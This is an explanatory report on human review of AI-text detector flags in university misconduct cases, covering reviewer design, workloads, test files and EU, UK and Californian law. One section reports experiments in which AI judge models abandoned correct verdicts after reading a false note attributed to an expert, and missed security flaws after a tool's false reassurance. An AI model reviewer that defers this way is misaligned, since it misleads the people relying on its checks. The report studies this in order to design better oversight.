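An accusation of cheating is serious, so students deserve a hearing where they can learn the evidence and reply to it, even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the classifier and most students will not change the result. The reviewer needs the power to drop a case, which means accepting that they will sometimes drop one against a student who cheated.

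Even if a detector were perfect, people would still have to decide whether the student had broken a rule, whether the student had understood it, and what penalty, if any, was fair.

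## How to arrange a review so that it catches errors

In the example of the 990 flagged essays, a careful reviewer prevents 63 of the 90 wrongful findings, while a deferential one prevents 9. The same person could be careful or deferential depending on the working conditions, so a university has to plan how the review is done as well as who does it.

### Which cases to send to a person

Under a "reject option", a classifier gives no answer when no answer is probable enough, and a person decides instead. Suppose a detector gives a calibrated probability *p* that AI wrote an essay, and that a review costs C_R. As before, C_FP is the cost of a wrongful finding and C_FN the cost of a missed case. If the reviewer is always right, a review is the cheapest choice when

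C_R ÷ C_FN < *p* < 1 − C_R ÷ C_FP

If the university weights a wrongful finding at 20, a missed case at 1 and a review at 0.2, it should review every case where the probability of guilt is between 20% and 99%.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and this changes the answer a great deal. The careful reviewer upholds 30% of false flags and drops 5% of real cases, so sending them a case has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05*p* + 6(1 − *p*). That is cheaper than dropping the case only if *p* is above about 89%, and cheaper than an automatic finding only if *p* is below about 98%. Sending a doubtful case to a person sounds cautious, but here it gives an honest student a 30% chance of a wrongful finding. If the reviewer upheld only 5% of false flags, the lower limit would fall to about 62%. (All this assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same for strong and weak cases.)

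A university should not use the upper limit to punish anyone automatically, because an accused student deserves a hearing no matter how high the probability is. It can still use the lower limit to decide which flags to ignore.

An organisation also cannot assume that its software will abstain. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that a system might not hand over an unusual case to a person even when it registers high uncertainty. Designers have to build this handover into the system.

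When an AI abstains on some questions, this can also change how people treat the answers it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal finance decisions and an AI that advised on either all of them or a random subset. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they found that AI less tiring. Other people tended to accept less. The advice was always sound, so the experiment could not show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

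"Learning to defer" goes further than the reject option by taking the person's ability into account. Developers train the system to predict who will do better on each case, and it refers the case if

P(the person is right) > P(the classifier is right)

Suppose a reject option refers every essay on which the detector is less than 90% likely to be right. The two rules can then disagree:

| Essay | Detector is right | Lecturer is right | Reject option chooses | Learning to defer chooses |
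|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts available | 80% | 65% | Lecturer | Detector |
| Full set of drafts | 92% | 98% | Detector | Lecturer |

To train such a system, developers need records of human decisions on cases with known answers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only one expert's decision per case and accounts for reviewers' workloads and for some errors being worse than others. Alves and colleagues tested it on fraud detection with simulated analysts, so its performance with real ones is unknown.

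Known answers are often missing too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a bank that declines a purchase and so never learns whether it was fraudulent. A university has the same problem with disputed essays, so it probably cannot train a system on its own past cases. Staff can still apply the principle by hand and prioritize cases where a person can get evidence the detector lacks.

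### How many cases reviewers can handle

The university should set the detector's threshold so that it produces no more flags than reviewers can properly examine. At 15 minutes each, 990 flags take about 250 hours to review, or more than six weeks of full-time work. If a proper review takes an hour, including a meeting with the student, 250 hours is enough for only 250 cases. In one version of the example, 700 of the flags had high scores and only five of those were false, while 85 of the 290 flags near the threshold were false. Ignoring the 290 weaker flags would miss 205 real cases, for a total harm of 205 units. The careful reviewer would wrongly uphold about 26 of those flags and drop about ten real cases, for a total harm of about 520 units. Raising the threshold would therefore do less harm and save 290 reviews. The university would still have 700 flags and time for only 250, so it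 would have to raise the threshold again, screen fewer assignments or find more staff.

Annual totals can hide a shortage of reviewers' time. *FiFAR* (2023), which describes a dataset for fraud detection research, distinguishes balancing people's work over a month from balancing it each day. Suppose half of the 990 flags arrive in the fortnight after a deadline, when reviewers have 40 hours available. Each file then gets less than five minutes, even if the office has plenty of time in the rest of the year.

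*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) counts waiting time as a disadvantage of referring a case, so referral becomes less worthwhile as the queue grows. An automated system can then refer fewer cases when reviewers are busy. For accusations of cheating this would be unfair, because two students with the same evidence against them could be treated differently depending on when their essays were due. The university should choose a threshold that it can keep to in its busiest fortnight, or allow more time for decisions.

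Who gets which case also matters. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* argues that a team's best analyst should decide only the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to go wrong. A university's most experienced officer could likewise take the files in which the drafts and the interview support different conclusions.

### Judging before seeing the score

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied this idea, known as "cognitive forcing", to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to request the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it,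 or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, participants in the forcing groups chose its ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI were right about 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right.

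Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do worse on the AI's errors when they trusted the system more. A university should therefore not choose a review procedure based on which one staff like best, although their opinion still matters because people may work around a procedure they hate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

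Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, mentions findings that forcing can worsen automation bias.

The forcing measure that a university could adopt most easily is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the tool's assessment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. In one case, a supposed AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards.

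Most of that advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change their judgment. Only 43.2% then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen the AI's assessment first. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright. Most of those who answered wrongly chose "medium probability" of guilt.

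A university that asks for a judgement before showing the score should therefore not let the reviewer revise that judgement after seeing the score. If a finding requires both a flag and the reviewer's independent agreement, the reviewer never needs to see the score. A reviewer who receives only flagged essays still knows that the detector flagged each one. Mixing in some unflagged essays would make the reviewer less sure of this, but would also mean more reading.

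Judging a case before seeing the tool's advice can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays of dogs with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own diagnoses first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer than the others, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

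Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke raise a similar concern in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, that people who judge first become anchored in their own prediction. A lecturer who has written that an essay sounds artificial may discount the student's drafts when they arrive a week later. The reviewer should therefore read the drafts and hear from the student before recording any judgement.

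### Adding a second reviewer

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose having a person and an AI judge each case independently. If the two agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. Using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten earlier experiments, the researchers calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The second person would be needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

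The method gained about 10 points when the AI was right and lost about 12 when it was wrong. The net effect was positive because the AI was right 77% of the time. That is a bad trade-off for a university that considers a wrongful finding much worse than a missed case. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the 990 flags, assuming both reviewers have the careful reviewer's error rates and err independently.

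| Rule | Wrongful findings | Real cases dropped | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 27 | 45 | 585 |
| A second reviewer breaks ties between the first and the detector | 46 | 2 | about 920 |
| Both reviewers must uphold the flag | 8 | 88 | about 250 |

Using a second reviewer to break ties does more harm than having a single reviewer, because an honest student who has convinced the first reviewer must also convince the second. Requiring both reviewers to uphold the flag does much less harm. The second reviewer would need to see only the 882 cases that the first upheld, but this still nearly doubles the work.

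The EDPS recommends this kind of double check, the "four-eyes principle", for critical decisions. The second person can either check the first one's decision or judge the case without knowing it. The figures in the table apply only to the second method, because a colleague who knows that the first reviewer upheld the flag may defer to that reviewer as readily as to the detector.

### What the reviewer should see

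If a reviewer does see the detector's output, its form can affect the decision. A verdict such as "AI-generated" doesn't show how strong the evidence is, and a percentage is easy to misread. If the university has measured the figures, it would be more informative to say that the detector flags about one in 100 honest essays, and that about 71% of flags with scores like this one have been right. The EDPS notes that even the colours on a screen can nudge a reviewer towards accepting an output too quickly, so it is better not to show the score in large red type.

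Explaining a flag could help a reviewer check it, but explanations don't always make decisions more accurate. The EDPS, which recommends explainable systems, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, sometimes with a computer's recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately.

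Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easy it is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two such tasks, finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it further. Someone who sees every step of a proposed path can add up the distances and find the mistake.

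A note that the third reference does not seem to exist is useful to a reviewer, who can look it up in a few minutes. So is a note that 900 words appeared in the document at once, since the student can explain where they came from. A detector's highlighted passages are much less useful. They show which sentences the software classed as AI-written, but a reviewer cannot tell who wrote a sentence by rereading it, and the highlighting may make ordinary phrases look suspicious.

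Holmberg and colleagues criticise systems that "recommend and defend", giving an answer and then arguing for it. One alternative they describe presents evidence for and against each possibility without recommending any. For a disputed essay, a page could list the invented reference alongside the dated drafts. They support their view with argument, not an experiment, but the format would at least prevent a file from containing only the case against the student.

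### Time, training and authority

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, the freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. An override button meets only the first condition.

The EDPS's account of Poland's job centres shows how human review can fail. Between 2014 and 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

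Training should include examples of the system's failures. The EDPS cites research showing that people who experience failures during training are less prone to automation bias. A university could show reviewers honest essays that its detector flagged, together with the drafts that cleared the students. It should also tell reviewers which mistake it considers worse. A reviewer who thinks the job is to catch cheats will treat an ambiguous file differently from one who has learned that a wrongful finding counts as much as 20 missed cases.

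Reviewers also need to know that they can disagree with the detector without suffering for it. The EDPS says that they can exercise real authority only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences. An officer whose manager praises a high number of findings has a reason to uphold weak flags. So does an officer who is blamed when a student they cleared turns out to have cheated, but whose upheld cases nobody checks.

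The EDPS suggests that reviewers might have to explain why they rejected an output. But if only rejections need an explanation, reviewers may make fewer of them, as participants did in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. A university should ask for written reasons whether a reviewer upholds or rejects a flag, and the reasons for upholding it should include something other than the score.

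### Testing reviewers with known answers

Airport security staff look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, but real weapons are rare. To keep screeners alert, some systems insert realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tell them whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends this technique, called Threat Image Projection, as a model for other kinds of oversight.

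A university could mix test files into its reviewers' ordinary work in the same way. For files known to be innocent, it could run its detector on essays written before ChatGPT and use the ones that are wrongly flagged. At a false positive rate of 1%, an archive of 10,000 essays would supply about 100. Many of these would lack drafts, so the university could also ask volunteers to write essays under supervision and keep every version. The detector would flag few of the volunteers' essays, but staff could attach an invented high score to test whether reviewers defer to it. For files known to be AI-written, volunteers could submit essays they had generated with AI. Staff should remove names and get consent where they need it, and reviewers should know that tests occur but not which files are tests.

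Suppose a reviewer upholds the flag on 18 of 20 files known to be innocent. The reviewer's estimated rate of wrongly upholding flags is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. Even the lower end is more than twice the careful reviewer's 30%, so 20 files are enough to reveal a serious problem. Identifying a good reviewer takes more files. If someone upheld six of the 20, the estimate would be 30%, but the interval would run from about 12% to 54%. With 30 out of 100, it would narrow to between 21% and 40%.

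The test must also include known-AI files, because a reviewer who drops every case would get a perfect result on the innocent ones. A useful score is the percentage of correct flags the reviewer upholds minus the percentage of false flags they uphold. The careful reviewer scores 65 percentage points (95 minus 30), the deferential one scores nine (99 minus 90), and someone who tosses a coin would score about zero.

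Organisations often judge a review by its override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject. This rate is easy to calculate but cannot show whether a review works. The careful reviewer drops 63 false flags and 45 correct ones, for an override rate of 10.9%. A reviewer who dropped 108 files at random would have the same override rate but remove only about ten false flags, leaving 80 wrongful findings.

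Berger and colleagues draw the same distinction between people's general readiness to accept advice and their ability to tell good advice from bad. In their data, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They were reluctant to take advice and also not very good at choosing which advice to take, but the override rate would measure only the reluctance.

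A very high or very low override rate is still a reason to investigate. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, which predicts reoffending by prisoners, only 3.2% of the time. Finding out whether the police and officials were right to agree so often would require cases with known answers.

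Test files also give reviewers the feedback that real cases rarely provide, so the university should use early results for training. If reviewers expect punishment for mistakes, they may spend their time trying to spot the test files.

The EDPS also discusses reviewing a sample of decisions when there are too many to check, but warns that the harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer finds an error, and that people outside the sample get no protection. A university could have a second officer re-examine a random sample of upheld flags to find errors that students did not appeal, but this should not replace individual reviews.

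### Can an AI model be the reviewer?

An AI model could help with the capacity problem by reading all 990 files in less time than a person needs for one, but models can also defer to what they are told. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, asked four AI models to judge whether other AI systems had completed tasks such as moving records between databases. The judges could run code and inspect the results themselves. When the researchers added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, the judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it, depending on the model and the task.

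The two Claude models in the experiment usually failed in a way that resembles strong automation bias in people. In 67% to 75% of the overturned verdicts, they investigated the work, reached the correct conclusion and then abandoned it to agree with the note. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success, which is worrying for anyone who wants a model to review accusations.

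When Brown and colleagues warned one model that earlier reviews might be unreliable, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%. But the share of the model's own mistakes that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found the opposite pattern in a different task. They asked AI models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes, some false, from an automated checking tool. False reassurances made the models miss more real flaws, lowering detection by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models often checked the line that an alarm mentioned and saw that nothing was wrong, but they tended to accept reassurances without checking.

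The difference may come from what the notes contained. Liu and Gao's alarms concerned a particular line of code, which the model could check, while the notes in the other experiment gave only an overall verdict and the authority behind it. A detector's score is more like the overall verdict because it gives a reviewer nothing specific to check.

Liu and Gao also tested remedies. Their most successful instruction did not work reliably on new code. A separate checking step did better. The model first compared each of the tool's claims with the code, then made its decision with a list of the claims that the code contradicted. This raised one model's accuracy under false reassurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained six percentage points, which could have been chance.

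Neither experiment involved student essays. Newer models may also behave differently, although the more capable judges in the experiment by Brown and colleagues were no less susceptible. Still, the results suggest giving a model narrow tasks and not showing it the detector's score. The model could check whether the cited books exist, or list the passages that changed between drafts, and a person could verify its answers. Asking it whether the essay "sounds like AI" would be running a second detector, which might have the same weaknesses as the first.

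A model is at least easy to test. A university could give it the same 200 files, whose correct answers are known, once with a high score attached and once without, and count how many of its answers changed. The university would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model. The model still could not give the student a hearing or take responsibility for the finding, so a person should still decide whether to uphold a flag.

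## What the law requires of human review

European law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, but it has far fewer rules for a person who simply agrees with the machine. A university can avoid the strictest rules by having somebody review each flag, and the law gives few details about how good that review must be.

### Decisions made solely by a machine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, binds any "controller", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use the data, so it covers universities as well as banks and government agencies. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's written answers are personal data. The same reasoning should apply to an essay.

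Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

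Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 give university admissions as an example of a decision with significant effects. Expulsion must be another, and failing a course probably is too, but asking a student to discuss an essay is not. A university that automatically failed every flagged student would therefore need to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22, but the article does not apply if a person really makes the decision.

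### What counts as a person's decision

According to the same guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

These criteria rule out a lecturer who has to report every flag and an officer who sees only the score. They are harder to apply to the deferential reviewer in the example of the 990 flags, who has the power to drop cases but upholds 90% of the false flags. This reviewer upholds 972 flags in all, or 98%, which looks like rubber-stamping, but even the careful reviewer upholds 882, or 89%, because most of the flags are right. A data protection authority that saw only these totals would have trouble telling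 which reviewer was exercising judgement.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in Article 22 of the GDPR. The article doesn't make clear how much a person must contribute to a decision, and an outsider can almost never prove that a person actually made it.

### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It described its method in broad terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

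The EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would otherwise have escaped Article 22 of the GDPR.

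Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as applying even when the final decision-maker has real power to decide differently. On that reading, Article 22 could apply to a university even if its lecturers are free to ignore a detector, depending on how heavily their decisions rely on its score.

The case concerned credit scores and contracts, so applying the ruling to detectors would extend it. The roles also differ, because SCHUFA was responsible for its own scores, while a detector company usually processes essays on a university's behalf. The university would then be answerable for both the score and the finding. The important similarity is that universities, like the lenders, rely on a number they cannot explain.

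A university could measure how much the score affects its decisions by giving two groups of reviewers the same test files and attaching a high score for only one group. If that group upheld far more of the accusations, the score would clearly be influencing its decisions.

### The right to an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be.

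A university could give a student that kind of explanation by running variations of the essay through the detector. Stray text such as a cover sheet can change the result, and a student would want to know if deleting it removed the flag. Explaining a trained classifier's response to the prose itself is much harder.

A company cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions covered by Article 22. If a university adds meaningful human review, the student may lose the right to an explanation of the score, but can still request a copy of their personal data. Even a good explanation might not show how often the detector flags honest work.

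### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights group EDRi, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company had designed its service around it. A private university that has contracts with its students might try to justify automated misconduct findings in the same way, though it would still have to offer human intervention afterwards.

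The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states' governments had agreed their negotiating position. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed their own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions adopt a final text.

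### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

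Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output ("automation bias"). Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This would address some of the failures behind the wrongful arrests in the United States, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

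Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, if such a decision significantly harms someone, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right includes decisions that a person makes with a system's help, which the GDPR's right to an explanation does not always cover.

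Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the GDPR would treat a university's findings as automated decisions if they depended decisively on the score, even if the university had trained its reviewers about automation bias as the AI Act requires.

### Whether an AI-text detector is high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the stand-alone systems that are high-risk. Its education entries cover systems for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The last entry probably excludes most uses of AI-text detectors, even when they are used to detect cheating, because it is limited to behaviour "during tests".

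The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret a test as a controlled situation, such as a supervised exam. They explicitly exclude software that checks homework and essays for plagiarism after students submit them. The draft does not mention AI-text detectors, but a detector used on a take-home essay seems to be excluded too. Software that watched students type an essay in an exam room and flagged suspected AI text would probably be high-risk.

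The guidelines define the evaluation of learning outcomes as appraising knowledge and skills against a standard, whereas a detector only estimates who or what wrote the text. A student could still argue that a detector evaluates learning outcomes, because a flag can turn a good mark into a zero and the guidelines include systems that significantly influence final grades. But if every tool that could lead to a lower mark were included, there would have been little reason to limit the entry on cheating to tests. The student's argument would be stronger against a marking system with a built-in detector that reduced the proposed grade, because the guidelines treat connected components as one system.

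Admissions are different because the draft classifies software as high-risk if it evaluates applications and can influence the outcome. A detector sold for screening application essays could well qualify. The same product might therefore be high-risk when used in admissions but not in misconduct cases, where it could lead to a student's expulsion. This difference is hard to justify from the student's point of view.

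Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk class, since the class depends on what the provider intends the system to do. But a provider can claim an exemption for a system that only performs a narrow or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already completed. For example, the draft would exempt an AI system that an exam supervisor uses to confirm or dismiss an existing suspicion about a student, because the supervisor has already made an assessment.

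That example is unconvincing, because a person who already suspects someone may be especially ready to believe a machine's result that matches the suspicion. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that education systems which profile students are always high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier had already criticised the exemptions for ignoring automation bias. Providers decide whether their systems qualify for an exemption, and no authority checks the decision first. The duty to warn about automation bias does not apply to systems outside the high-risk class.

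The guidelines are not binding and could still change. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI*, the Commission is expected to finish them before the high-risk rules take effect.

However the AI Act classifies a detector, Article 4 requires universities, like every other organisation that uses AI, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026 they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but they no longer have to guarantee any specific level. A short briefing on false positives might satisfy the duty.

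### The delay to December 2027

The European Union's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, including those used in education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

If a system is on the market before the rules apply, they will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could matter to a public university that uses a detector for admissions. But companies update detectors often, and a major update might bring one under the rules sooner.

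The regulation attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. If a provider follows the official "harmonised" standards, its system is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management. A provider therefore has no harmonised standard for showing that people can oversee its system effectively.

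### Britain and California

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation can now generally make significant decisions by machine if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

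The British act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The act does not set out what a reviewer must do, but ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision falls outside these rules only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

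| | EU (GDPR) | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions by machine alone | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Generally allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with notice and usually a choice between opting out and a human appeal |
| What a reviewer must do for the decision to count as human | Have authority and competence, and consider all relevant data (guidelines) | Be meaningfully involved | Understand the output, analyse it with other evidence, and be able to change the decision |
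| Universities covered | Public and private | Public and private | Only for-profit ones that meet certain thresholds |

California's rules list suspension and expulsion among the decisions they cover, but public and non-profit universities are exempt. The rules would not have helped Orion Newby even if Adelphi, a non-profit university, had been in California. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially assisted a person's decision, but the regulator dropped this. As a result, the rules don't cover a decision if its reviewer meets the three conditions, even if that reviewer accepts nearly every false flag.

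### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

The AI Act goes further than these laws by mentioning automation bias, but its duty concerns awareness of the bias, which is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this duty as a requirement to display a notice. A detector company might add a line under the score warning lecturers not to over-rely on it. The lecturers would then be aware of the problem in some sense, but might defer to the score just as often.

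The EU AI Act also places the duty to raise awareness of automation bias mainly on the wrong organisation, the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and whether staff can safely disagree with the tool. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly read Articles 14 and 26 together and require deployers to raise awareness too, but the Act does not explicitly require this.

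Proving a breach would be difficult because a single mistake is weak evidence of its cause. Suppose an authority wants to know whether a reviewer is the deferential one, who upholds 90% of false flags, or the careful one, who upholds 30%. The deferential reviewer is only three times as likely to uphold one false flag. That reviewer would be 243 times as likely (3^5) to uphold five out of five, if the errors were independent. But the authority would first have to know that all five students were innocent, and with disputed essays it usually cannot.

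Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise. The employer's overseer might still consider the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use a different test. Nobody could then be certain that the overseer had deferred to a wrong output.

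They conclude that courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials and the time spent on each decision. If an officer upheld a finding 40 seconds after opening a long file of drafts, that would be strong evidence of a poor review. A longer time would be weaker evidence of a good one, because people can look at evidence without taking it in.

Naming only one bias could also encourage the opposite mistake. A provider that wanted to avoid blame for over-reliance could design its system to make overseers doubt every output, which would lead them to reject more correct ones. That may be acceptable in misconduct cases, but in cancer screening it could lead to deaths.

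### Requiring evidence that review works

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require more than awareness of automation bias, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers and deployers must keep up with it. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to demand everywhere. A checklist of known causes and remedies would be cheaper.

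A checklist would at least reveal impossible workloads and reviewers with no authority. It could not show whether a review catches errors, and the evidence for some items would be mixed. For example, in one experiment, asking reviewers to judge a case before seeing the tool's assessment lost most of its benefit once they could revise their answers.

Testing reviewers directly need not be very expensive where the right answers are available. The law could set a standard for reviewers' performance on the test files that a university might use for training. For example, it could require them to uphold fewer than half of the false flags and at least a minimum share of the correct ones. Fifty false flags would usually be enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who defers to the tool.

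This approach avoids the main problems of proof, because it uses many decisions and the authority knows which flags are false. It would work more easily for detectors, fraud checks and medical images than for disputes about fairness. The authority would have to select the files and reviewers itself, since a university could otherwise choose easy cases and its most careful staff.

EU law already comes closer to this for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) notes in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that the Platform Work Directive provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take *or support*. It therefore covers decisions a manager makes by agreeing with the software, as well as those the software makes alone. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

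The directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of these decisions on workers at least every two years. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee the systems, and must not dismiss or discipline them for overriding an automated decision. The directive does not require platforms to test reviewers on cases with known answers, so a platform could evaluate its decisions without learning how many errors its reviewers miss. But a similar law for universities would give reviewers protection that neither the GDPR nor Article 26 of the AI Act expressly provides.

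## Deciding an academic misconduct case after a detector has flagged the work

Universities decide most misconduct cases under their own rules. When a student complains to a court or an ombudsman, the main questions are whether the university followed those rules and whether the student had a fair chance to respond to the allegation. Much therefore depends on what staff do in the first few weeks after a flag, while the student still remembers writing the essay and has the drafts.

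### What a flag can start

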